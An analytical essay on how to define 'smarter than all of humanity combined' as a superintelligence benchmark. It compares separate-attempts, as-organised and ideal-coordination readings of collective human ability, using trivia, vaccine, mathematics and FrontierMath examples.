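# What "all of humanity combined" means as a benchmark for AI

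## What does "smarter than all of humanity combined" leave unsaid?

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose thinking far exceeds that of humans. Anyone who defines it or forecasts its arrival has to specify which humans they are comparing it with. Some writers choose a single person, such as the leading expert in a field. Others choose all of humanity taken together. Elon Musk, among others, has predicted when AI will be "smarter than all of humanity combined". The choice of humans determines how well an AI must perform to count as superintelligent.

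The claim that an AI is smarter than all of humanity combined is neither true nor false until someone specifies how the people work together. Eight billion people with the same brains would produce very different output if they never spoke to one another, if they had today's governments, firms and universities, or if they all worked toward the same goal.

### Each person, or everyone together

"Outperforms all humans" can mean that an AI beats each person individually or that it beats everyone at once, as a single opponent. A chess program meets the first standard if it would win a separate game against every living person. To meet the second, it would have to beat a team made up of all of humanity, and someone would first have to decide how that team chooses its moves.

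Let *B*(*x*) be the score of the best expert on task *x*, meaning the person who performs best on that task. An AI that scores above *B*(*x*) has outperformed every individual, and *B*(*x*) is a definite number regardless of how people coordinate. Let *H*(*x*, *c*) be what humanity achieves jointly on task *x* when people coordinate in way *c*. Individual scores alone don't determine *H*, because it also depends on *c*. Most statements about "all of humanity" don't specify *c*.

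The early definitions avoid the problem by comparing AI with individuals. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that would far outdo "any man however clever" at every intellectual activity. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, still makes this comparison in its 2025 statement *The Problem*, which is about "AI more capable than any human".

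Good chose his definition because designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpasses people at all such activities could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones again. But people mostly design machines in teams. In the same 1998 paper, Bostrom put the number of engineers needed to produce a new computer chip at about 400. Good's argument seems to require a machine that can outdo those engineers as a team, and a machine that outthinks each of them individually would not necessarily do that.

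Bostrom considered groups at the time and ruled them out as superintelligences. He granted that companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but said that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than one brain at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. The company's response is one employee trying to stop the thief, no faster than any other person would be. Any cleverness the company adds came months earlier, when it worked out its procedures.

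Even "any human" is ambiguous. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing down effective plans, but he had to clarify that he meant any one person judged across many domains, not the best person in each. Averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey, the AI's plans would be better than any individual's, but in a given industry some specialist might still write a better one. Beating the best expert in every domain is harder because the AI can face a different person on each task. That standard in a sense already compares AI with a group, though one whose members never need to talk to each other.

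Some writers on AI risk now reserve "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI far beyond humanity as a whole, and use "superintelligence" for machines that merely surpass every individual. They expect people to have some chance of surviving a mistake with the weaker kind and almost none with the stronger. It therefore matters a good deal what level of ability "humanity as a whole" represents, and the new term does not specify it.

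### Bostrom's collective superintelligence

By 2014 Bostrom had come to count groups as possible superintelligences. His book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence. The first does what a human mind does, but faster. The second thinks better in quality and can do things that people in practice cannot. The third is collective, which the wiki entry *Collective superintelligence* defines as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across a wide range of very general domains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, such a system does best on tasks that can be split into parts and worked on in parallel, and it can be improved by adding more intellects or organising them better.

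Bostrom's definition describes a system that could surpass humanity combined, not humanity itself, and a million cooperating AI programs could meet it. Its benchmark is "any current cognitive system", which includes present-day humanity as it happens to be organised. Bostrom explicitly tied the threshold to the early twenty-first century. He thought that humanity's collective intelligence had already grown by very large factors, so much so that today's level approaches superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene.

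If better organisation is one of the two routes to collective superintelligence, then people could in principle reach Bostrom's threshold without any new brains or computers, just by working together far better than they do now. An AI that had outperformed humanity the year before might then no longer do so.

### Three readings and a pub quiz

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys groups that outperform their members, including a team of friends on trivia night. A quiz illustrates what "combined" can mean. Suppose sixty people in a pub are asked twenty questions, and the best player would get thirteen right alone. How many would the whole pub get right?

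- **Separate-attempts reading.** Everyone fills in a sheet in silence and the host collects the pile. For eighteen of the questions, at least one sheet has the right answer. Applied to humanity, this reading takes the combined results of people who each work alone and share nothing until they finish.
- **As-organised reading.** People sit with the friends they came with. The tables compete, the loudest voice often wins, and somebody who knows the answer is at the bar. The winning table gets fifteen. Applied to humanity, this is performance with present institutions, incentives and division of effort.
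- **Ideal-coordination reading.** The whole room becomes one team that wants one good sheet. Each question goes to whoever is likeliest to know, and people say half-remembered facts aloud in case they help. The room gets nineteen. Applied to humanity, this is the best result people could reach with shared goals, the best division of work and free communication.

A machine that scores sixteen beats the best player and the winning table, but loses to the pile of sheets and to the united room. Whether it is smarter than "the whole pub combined" depends on which of these the phrase refers to.

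The numbers are invented. Players knew the answers to seventeen of the eighteen questions that the pile covers. The other question asked for a year, everybody guessed, and somebody happened to be right. The united room misses that question because nobody can tell which guess is right, but it answers two questions that nobody could answer alone, where one player remembered the actor and another remembered the film. The pile scores eighteen only if the host, who has the answers, may pick the right one out of it for each question. If the players have to settle each question by a vote, the score could fall below the best player's thirteen.

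Ideal coordination can never give a worse result than the as-organised reading, since people free to choose any arrangement could keep the one they have. Either the as-organised or the separate-attempts reading can give the better result, depending on the task. Separate attempts do better at the quiz. But a hospital, another of AI Impacts' examples, can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there, and the same staff working alone could not match it, however cleverly someone sorted their results afterwards. For some tasks, the choice of reading hardly matters. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, with very little coordination.

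### What coordination consists of

"Coordination" covers at least five things: who takes part, who does what, what they tell each other, whether they want the same thing, and who picks the result. Each can be specified without the others, and in practice authors specify some and leave the rest open.

Adding people does not automatically improve the result. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. "All of humanity combined" does not specify whether the eight billion include toddlers and people who have never heard of the subject, or whether those people have to contribute. A larger group can do at least as well as any smaller group within it if the extra people may sit out, but it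 can do much worse if everyone must have a say.

When the members have different skills, how they divide the work matters more than how many of them there are. AI Impacts cites *I, Pencil*, an essay on how many separate trades it takes to make one pencil. Each trade requires skills that take a long time to learn, and no pencil-maker knows them all. The logger and the graphite miner also don't need to care about pencils or each other, because prices link their work. People can therefore achieve some things together without shared goals. But shared goals matter a lot where people gain by holding things back, as when rival laboratories keep their failed experiments to themselves and end up repeating each other's.

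Communication helps a group with some tasks and can hurt it with others. Teaching someone a method usually takes less effort than letting them rediscover it, and people who talk can catch one another's errors. But when many people estimate a quantity, their random errors tend to cancel out in the average, and that works best if they have not first influenced each other. *Collective Cognition*, an annotated reading list, includes a complaint that James Surowiecki, who popularised the "wisdom of crowds", pictures group thinking only as many independent guesses scattered around the truth. That makes it hard for him to explain science and democracy, where the thinking happens largely in the exchange between people. A well-coordinated humanity would presumably use both approaches and know which suits each task.

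The last thing left unspecified is how the final answer is chosen. Trivia teams typically go with the suggestion the group finds most credible, a market settles on a price, and an examiner with an answer key looks up what is correct. The quiz showed how much the method of choosing can matter even when everything else stays the same. Writers on superintelligence probably mention this part least.

The three readings differ in how they set these five factors. Under the separate-attempts reading, people exchange no information until the end. The as-organised reading leaves all five as they are in the world, and the ideal-coordination reading sets each to whatever helps most. Many intermediate cases are possible. For example, people might share a goal but still be slow to find out what others know.

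### What authors have specified

Three recent definitions use groups as the opponent. One is Ngo's. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, gives another. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) includes the third in a set of AI levels modelled on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command. None of the three definitions specifies all five parts.

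| Part of coordination | Ngo | Genewein and colleagues | Chojecki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Any *n* people; everyone alive when *n* is 8 billion | The best choice from the whole population, down to one person | Vetted experts; number open |
| Who does what | Open | The best arrangement, by implication | Open |
| What they tell each other | They work "together"; how freely they talk is open | Open, beyond "well-coordinated" | Open, including whether they talk at all |
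| Whether they want the same thing | Open | Yes, by implication | Open |
| Who picks the result | Open | Open | Open; a fixed rule then scores it |

Ngo starts from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the usual term for a machine with roughly human ability across most mental work. He defines a *t*-AGI as one that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at quick trivia, and a one-month AGI at things like founding a startup. To describe systems beyond the human range, he adds a number of people, so that a (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats "any group of *n* humans working together" for time *t*. He writes that when he thinks about superintelligence, he typically has a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI in mind.

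Ngo's word "any" determines who takes part when *n* is small, because to beat any group of ten, the AI must beat the ten best-suited people on Earth. At eight billion there is only one possible group, so the difficulty depends on what "working together" means. If all eight billion must contribute, they might spend most of the year organizing themselves, and a good team of ten thousand could set a higher bar. Ngo's scale gets reliably harder as *n* grows only if people who aren't needed can stay out of the way. This suggests something like ideal coordination, although Ngo does not say so.

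He might answer that it hardly matters. His framework also leaves open exactly how expert the human experts should be, and he doubts that choice makes much difference. Someone could say the same of coordination, on the grounds that an AI that passes one of the bars will soon pass the others. That position is coherent, but it assumes that the gaps between the bars are small relative to the speed of AI progress, and the definition gives no evidence for or against that assumption.

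Genewein and colleagues come closest to specifying what the phrase means. Their artificial superintelligence must outperform "large human-expert collectives" on virtually all tasks. They chose a group as the comparison because the AI may itself be millions of instances working in parallel, and they preferred a high bar to arguing about what counts as one individual. A footnote explains that "collective" refers to the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or a group of the optimal size.

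The footnote in effect sets the benchmark at the highest score any possible group of people could achieve, counting a single person as a group. The benchmark therefore can't be lower than the best expert's score. Bostrom's old objection about conversation also no longer applies, because a collective that may act through one member can choose someone who talks well.

The term "well-coordinated" remains vague. It fits both a well-run company and an imaginary team whose members absorb each other's notes instantly. The same paper's abstract refers more loosely to a system more capable than "large organizations of humans", which sounds like organisations as they exist. The word "hypothetically" in the footnote suggests an ideal group instead. Genewein and colleagues later limit the group's size, time and technology, but those limits do not settle how well its members cooperate.

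Genewein and colleagues also consider a different test and decide against it. Under their "human obsolescence" definition, an AI is superintelligent when it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They think this would set a higher bar, possibly a much higher one, and worry that readers would conclude that humans had become superfluous, when it still takes humans to get results that humans find worthwhile. This test also has the coordination problem, because a mediocre AI would pass if the humans helping it were so badly organised that they added little.

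Chojecki compares AI with "expert ensembles". To reach his superintelligence level, an AI must, among other conditions, outscore them in every family of tasks under the same constraints. He subtracts the ensemble's average quality from the AI's, divides by the standard error of the difference, and suggests requiring a result of at least two. It is unclear whether the experts in an ensemble work separately or together. In machine learning, the word usually means several models that make predictions separately, with a rule for combining them, which would put Chojecki near the separate-attempts reading. But elsewhere he mentions "expert-team performance" as a reference point, which suggests people who work together.

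Whether "combined" lets the experts talk to each other can decide the result. Suppose quality is scored from 0 to 1, a family contains 100 tasks, and the gap between AI and humans varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the average gap is then 0.01, so a lead of 0.02 is enough to judge the AI better. But if talking to each other would raise the same experts' average score by 0.03, the AI would trail by 0.01.

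Chojecki measures the AI's coordination carefully. He runs the system with one active agent and then with several, on the same tasks and total budget, and measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the team captures. A system that scores 0.6 alone and 0.8 as a team has captured half of the remaining 0.4. He then deducts for deadlocks, loops and excess chatter. A tester could run the same comparison on the human experts and publish it next to their score, but Chojecki doesn't ask for this.

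## What can humanity do as it is organised now?

The as-organised reading allows at least three results to be used as the benchmark: the best one on record, what a given budget would buy today, and what people achieve when they treat a problem as an emergency. Scoring it is therefore less simple than looking up what humanity has already done, though it may seem the easiest of the three readings to score.

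Humanity's score can differ a lot depending on whether it counts what people have already done, what they could do on the AI's budget, or what they could do in an emergency. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 problems, chosen for difficulty and interest from 652 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had solved any of the 68 by August 2026, so humanity's score on record was zero, and an AI needed only one solution to beat it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark (2026) lists a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. For $300, a mathematician who earns $100,000 a year would work for about six hours and almost certainly solve nothing on the list, so the AI wins on the budget measure too. Nobody knows the emergency score. If governments paid the thousand best-suited mathematicians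 to work only on these problems for a year, they might solve five or thirty, and either would beat the AI's two.

The record isn't always the lowest of the three. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and for decades afterwards no country could have sent another at short notice. For landing people on the Moon, the record would therefore have been a higher bar for an AI than what humanity could readily do in 1995.

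### Vaccines before and after 2020

Before 2020, the mumps vaccine had been the fastest to develop, taking about four years, from 1963 to 1967. Ten years or more was typical. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. On 2 December, 326 days later, Britain authorised the vaccine that BioNTech and Pfizer had developed against it.

Suppose that in 2019 someone had built an AI that could take an unfamiliar virus and deliver an approved vaccine in two years. That would have been half the record time and about a fifth of the time an ordinary vaccine programme took. A year later, the same companies, scientists and regulators that had been slower than the AI in 2019 would have been faster than it by more than twelve months.

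Very little of the time saved came from faster thinking. Moderna, another manufacturer, settled on the design of its vaccine within two days of seeing the genome. The rest of the year went to testing and production, which money and priorities can speed up. Companies normally finish one stage of trials before they pay for the next, because most candidates fail. In 2020 they overlapped the stages and built production lines for vaccines that might not work. Governments took on much of the financial risk. In July, for example, months before the trial results were available, the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine won approval. Regulators read the data as it came in instead of waiting for a complete file.

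The case somewhat overstates what urgency can do by itself. Researchers had already spent decades on the underlying technology and years on related coronaviruses. The pandemic also made the trials faster. Pfizer's main trial needed enough volunteers to fall ill to compare the vaccine with a placebo, and because the virus was spreading everywhere, 170 of about 43,000 fell ill within four months. The same trial for a rare disease could take years. Urgent efforts also sometimes fail. Scientists identified HIV in 1983, and forty years and many billions of dollars later they still had no licensed vaccine.

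The emergency score is perhaps best treated as the top of the as-organised range. The 2020 effort relied on existing firms, regulators and hospitals, and the power to declare an emergency is part of how governments are organised. But an emergency effort also changes incentives and the division of effort, so there seems to be some case for excluding it from the as-organised reading. The emergency score is also the hardest to find out, since most problems never become emergencies.

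### Why the record falls short

For many problems, the record is low because few people have tried to solve them. The mathematicians who contributed problems to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark of open problems, which is separate from the Erdős collection, estimated how many people had seriously attempted each one. The estimate was only two to four people for some problems and 50 to 100 for others. The contributors also guessed how long the most suitable mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of success. Their answers ranged from one to four weeks up to three to ten years, though they warned that these guesses might be no better than noise. If a problem really would take the right person a month, it is open mainly because that person has been working on other things.

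Rewards help decide what people do instead. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) says he never properly wrote down his best theorem. He had already left academia for a startup, so he announced the result in a remark on the last slide of a talk and hoped that someone younger would work it out in full. Nobody had a reason to, because he had already claimed the credit. Larger rewards don't necessarily fix the problem. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems since 2000, and that mathematicians had solved one by the start of 2026. The winner of such a prize receives the money only at the end, so it doesn't pay anyone's salary during the years of trying.

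People also work on problems that others have already solved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) mentions a conjecture that Erdős posed decades after a passing example in a 1947 paper had disproved it.

Yudkowsky argued in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that neglect, misdirected rewards and duplication often persist instead of being noticed and corrected. He asked when an outsider should expect to find an improvement that society has missed, and sorted the reasons why people don't make known improvements into three groups.

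The first is that the people who decide don't benefit from deciding well. Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. He thought its monetary policy was far too tight and cost the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. The bank's governors did not lose that money themselves, and an economist who spotted the error could not earn anything by correcting it.

The second reason is that the people who know something can't convince the people who need to know it. A buyer who can't tell a good used car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so owners of good cars don't sell. A funder who can't tell a promising research proposal from a hopeless one has a similar problem.

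Yudkowsky puts most weight on the third: people can be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, a situation where nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. For example, researchers submit to prestigious journals because hiring committees look for papers there, and the committees do so because good researchers submit to those journals. Everyone might prefer a different system, but the first researcher to stop submitting to those journals would lose out on jobs.

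All three cause humanity to achieve less than people already know how to achieve. This lowers the bar for an AI that only has to produce a better answer, but not for one that also has to get the answer adopted. An AI with a better monetary policy, for example, would still have had to persuade the Bank of Japan to use it. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky describes people who failed because they supposed that "they can win just by doing better on the axis they care about".

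### Share prices and neglected questions

How hard it is to beat humanity as organised therefore depends heavily on the task. The book's preface starts from efficient markets, where clever individuals should doubt that they can spot a mispriced asset. Yudkowsky holds, and one *Book Review* agrees, that the most efficient prices in the world are the short-term prices of liquid financial assets, such as large companies' shares, relative to each other.

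Anyone who finds an error in a share price can profit from it. A trader who notices that a share is too cheap buys it, which pushes the price up until it is no longer cheap. Thousands of well-paid people with fast computers do this all day. The price reflects what they collectively know, although they share no goal and try to hide their reasoning from each other. To predict next week's prices better than the market does, an AI has to find something that none of them has yet traded on. Even most professional fund managers do worse than an index fund over a decade or more, after fees. On this task the record may be fairly close to what people could achieve however they were organised, although traders who pooled their secrets would presumably do better.

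House prices are easier to improve on as estimates of value. An observer may be able to tell that houses in a city cost too much, but has no simple way to bet on a fall, so the error can last for years. It is easier still to improve on the world's answers to many research questions, because no price exists and possibly nobody has looked. A careful person can sometimes do so in an afternoon.

An AI could therefore outperform humanity as organised on thousands of obscure questions and still be worse at pricing a single share. A claim that AI has passed "all of humanity" because it made new discoveries needs some evidence of how hard people had been trying to make them.

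### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics currently offers the best evidence, because people have long kept lists of unsolved problems and a solution is either right or wrong. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) used zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature, to rank open problems for every year since 1975 by how often papers mentioned them in their titles and abstracts. It also recorded when each problem was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four.

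| Rank by mentions | Resolved 1975–2025 | Rate per problem | Resolved since May 2026 | Rate per problem | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% a year | 5 | 95% a year | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% a year | 4 | 38% a year | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% a year | 23 | 62% a year | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% a year | 63 | 60% a year | 47 times |

The recent rates are annualised from about half a year of data. The older rates most directly measure what humanity can do as it is organised now. With the universities, journals and rewards of the past fifty years, humanity resolved about 1% of its most-discussed problems each year. At that pace, the average problem would stay open for about a century.

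People working without AI did not slow down in 2026. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes Binder's breakdown of the 95 problems resolved from the top 300. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88, and people alone resolved seven in the same months. From 1975 to 2025, the yearly average was three or four.

Many of the 88 involved mathematicians who chose the problem or steered the work, so that comparison is not quite AI against humanity. Credit can be hard to assign, as Epoch AI found with its own benchmark. When a team found a polynomial with the symmetry group M23, one member said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. Epoch first listed the solution as human, then introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases in September 2026, according to its *FrontierMath* changelog. Fewer people now work without AI, so comparisons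 with AI will soon have to use old records of what humans did alone. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

Binder's ranking also has weaknesses. It counts mentions, but a paper that mentions a problem may not be trying to solve it. Many papers mention the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, because they assume it and derive something else. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* points out that people may remember old conjectures more readily if someone solved them, so lists of famous problems can mislead about the rate of solutions. Ranking problems year by year should reduce this bias, though perhaps not remove it. Neither weakness seems nearly large enough to produce a speed-up of 40 times or more.

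The count includes only problems that mathematicians wrote about a lot, so it can't show how AI does on questions that received little human effort. There is other evidence on those. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of results from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully or partly solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted. Volunteers and their AI agents also solved about two thousand smaller, more obscure problems in a few weeks through a website called Left to Solve, according to Techno | Phil | oSoph.

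AI also does far better on the budget measure. Binder estimates that computing cost an average of $110 per problem across the nine problems with usable data. He assumes that a human solution takes at least one paper's worth of effort, or 0.37 years of full-time research, which would cost $37,000 at the salary assumed above. Those figures leave out failed attempts. Leech and colleagues put the cost of each OpenAI result at very roughly $100 to $1,000, but if each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the true cost per result is about eleven times higher. In most cases, that is still less than the cost of a mathematician's paper. Binder treats the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as an outlier. It took about $2.7 million of computing, or 27 years of the mathematician's salary.

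### Did AI win by ability or by attention?

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still deny that we can learn much about intelligence from them. On this view, AI wins because it can try everything, while the few people able to solve a given problem have other things to do.

An experiment from late 2025 provides good evidence for the sceptic. Feng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran an AI agent on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. It returned 212 possible answers. After weeding out errors and misread questions, the team had 13 meaningful solutions, eight of them to problems already solved in the literature. None of the five that seemed new amounted to a research paper. The team concluded that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty" and that the right expert could easily have dealt with any of them.

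Human attention had a similar effect on the same list. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Bloom hoped modern techniques would clear away the more obscure questions and leave a core of hard ones. It also reports that 111 problems went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some because people found solutions that were years old.

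By August 2026 AI had done much more, and Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) offered a stronger version of the objection. It sorted the AI results into counterexamples and known techniques that experts had not applied to the problem at hand. The claim about counterexamples has not held up. By Binder's count, about one in five of AI's solutions to top-300 problems was an explicit counterexample, while for people's solutions over the past decade the share was one in four. The claim about known techniques has some support from mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that a trick he had used for years turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He calls the solutions "deeply creative", but with enough time and the right conversations he might have found at least one of them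 himself.

AI's speed-up is 96 times for the top ten problems on Binder's list and 47 times for ranks 101 to 300. If the speed-up came only from people having ignored the problems, it should be smaller for the top ten. Ten problems are a small sample, and Binder notes that luck or extra effort by the AI companies may have raised the top-ten figure. Still, neglect is least plausible for those problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician proved with Claude in November 2026, had been open since 1859. The Jacobian conjecture, about when one polynomial map can undo another, had been open since 1939 when an AI model resolved it in July (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*).

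The Erdős problems allow a rougher test that controls for whether AI has tried a problem. In December 2025, DeepMind's agent tried every open problem on Bloom's list, presumably including most of the 68 that Bloom later picked as especially hard, and produced no results of that standard. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 had solutions. Many came from OpenAI's October release, at a cost per result not wildly different from GPT-6 Astra's $300. The difference between the two systems' results is hard to explain without a large gain in ability.

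Attention and ability probably both contributed, in proportions that vary by problem. Separating them properly would require a record of how much human effort each problem had received. The cryptographer Matthew Green has tried to estimate this for the mathematical problems that protect encrypted data. *Measuring Human Cryptanalysis Effort* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Green used AI models to go through about sixteen thousand papers and estimate the years of research on each problem. The method misses unpublished failed attempts and secret work by intelligence agencies. A similar estimate for Binder's 300 problems would at least show whether AI does better where people had tried less.

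One can also accept the sceptic's account but deny that it matters, because an AI's effects depend on what people have actually done, not on what they could have done with more time. If an AI finds a flaw in a bank's software, the bank is just as exposed even if any competent engineer who looked would have seen the flaw. Similarly, a drug that an AI finds for a disease no company thought worth studying still cures the patient, even if an ordinary laboratory could have found it.

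The reply is strongest for effects that arrive before people can react. Over a longer period, people can change their priorities (the bank can hire the engineer), and their past record is then no longer the right measure of what they can do. In 2020, governments and drug companies developed Covid vaccines in less than a year, much faster than past experience suggested they could, although they had a clear threat to respond to and already knew most of what they needed to do.

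## What do billions of separate attempts add up to?

Under the separate-attempts reading, everyone works alone and an evaluator then combines the results. The evaluator could add them up, count the problems that at least one person solved, or keep only the best attempt. Adding can make humanity's score billions of times a typical person's, while keeping the best attempt gives roughly the best expert's score.

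### Sum, coverage and best attempt

Suppose *n* people work separately and person *i* produces an amount *x*ᵢ. Their total output is

*S* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ

If a thousand people each transcribe 20 pages of parish records in a day, they transcribe 20,000 pages in total. That sum is a sensible measure when each piece of work is useful by itself, but it overstates what was achieved when people duplicate each other's work. If all thousand picked the same 20 pages, the sum would still be 20,000, but the archive would gain only 20 transcribed pages.

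For a problem that a person either solves or doesn't, coverage is more useful. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that person *i* solves it. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is one minus the probability that everyone fails:

*C* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If three people have chances of 50%, 20% and 10% of solving a problem, they all fail with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the chance that somebody succeeds is 64%. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance, the chance that somebody would succeed would be 99.97%. Averaging *C* over many problems gives the group's expected coverage score, the share of problems that at least one member solves.

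When attempts vary in quality and only one is needed, the measure is the best single attempt:

*M* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Suppose the quality of attempts follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten attempts averages about 65, the best of a thousand 82, the best of a million 99 and the best of eight billion 114. Going from one attempt to ten adds about 15 points, as does going from a million to eight billion. If exceptional attempts are more common than a bell curve implies, the gains shrink more slowly.

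### Eight teams and 23 problems

In 2025, Epoch AI held a contest at MIT that lets us compare all three measures on the same problems. The contest used FrontierMath questions, which are very hard but, unlike the open problems in the previous section, have known answers. About forty strong mathematics students and subject specialists formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 questions, with internet access but no AI. People could talk within a team but not between teams, so only the teams worked separately. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the same questions.

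| Measure | Correct answers | Share of the 23 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all eight teams | about 35 | more than 100% |
| Coverage: questions at least one team solved | 8 | 35% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |

The AI beat the average team, but it solved one fewer question than the best team and three fewer than the number solved by at least one team. Adding up the teams' scores is useless here because it counts the same solution again each time another team finds it.

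The teams largely solved the same questions. If each had an independent 19% chance on every question, the coverage formula predicts that together they would have solved 81% of them. They solved 35%, about what two independent teams would have solved. On average, more than four of the eight teams solved each of the eight questions that anyone solved, and no team solved the other fifteen.

Some questions were harder than others, which is enough to make the teams fail on the same ones. But people from the same place also tend to have the same gaps in expertise. Boston's mathematicians, for example, include few specialists in analysis. The organisers chose questions that suited the people who came, but on the full benchmark the lack of analysts would have hurt every team, and a ninth team from Boston would probably have helped less than a first team from somewhere else.

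Epoch AI put the fair human baseline for the contest at about 20–30%, between the average of 19% and the coverage score of 35%. It considered the average too low because no team had specialists in all four advanced fields, and the coverage score too high because it gives humans up to eight tries at each question and the AI only one. When Epoch adjusted for the full benchmark's mix of difficulty, the average rose to about 30% and coverage to 52%. But the same adjustment predicted that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, and it actually scored 19%, so the adjusted human figures are not very reliable.

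Between them, the human teams also solved every question that o4-mini solved, so adding its solutions to theirs would have left the combined coverage at eight. A model that solved five of the other fifteen questions would have had the same 22% score but raised the combined coverage to thirteen. Comparing percentages misses this difference. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions to open Erdős problems added to what all human attempts had covered, even though its score on those problems was only 3%, compared with o4-mini's 22%.

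Current models score far above all the human figures from the contest. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, the difficulty levels the contest drew on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that model's score on the harder Tier 4 as 97.6%. The human and AI scores are not perfectly comparable, because the teams in 2025 worked on an older version of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them, so the teams may have lost marks for correct answers. Still, even the teams' combined coverage would come near 87% only if errors accounted for most of their failures.

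### Finding the right answer in the pile

A coverage score depends on someone who can recognise a correct answer, and humanity has no answer key for an open problem.

In the earlier example, eight billion people each have a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, so on average eight of them will be. A judge who spent one minute on each answer would need about 15,000 years. A much faster judge who accepted every correct answer and only 1% of the wrong ones would accept 80 million wrong answers along with the eight correct ones. The coverage of 99.97% means that there is almost certainly a solution among the answers, but nobody would know which one it was.

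Some fields have quick and reliable ways to check an answer. For its Erdős benchmark, Epoch AI requires answers in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. A computer could find the one valid proof among millions of bad ones, so coverage is a realistic measure of what a large group could deliver. A ten-year economic forecast can't be checked until the ten years are over, so people who had worked on one separately would have to vote or take an average.

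Coverage also leaves out the number of attempts. Epoch AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The same is true of most human mathematics, where people publish their proofs but few publish their failed attempts. If one group solves a problem on its second try and another on its ten-thousandth, both have covered it. That may be fine for someone who wants the solution, as long as the attempts took few resources, but coverage is a much poorer measure of how able the people in either group are.

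### How ARC-AGI-2 arrived at 100%

Coverage scores have strongly influenced how people interpret the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the 100 private puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. Pooling their results raised the score only slightly because each person was already close to the maximum.

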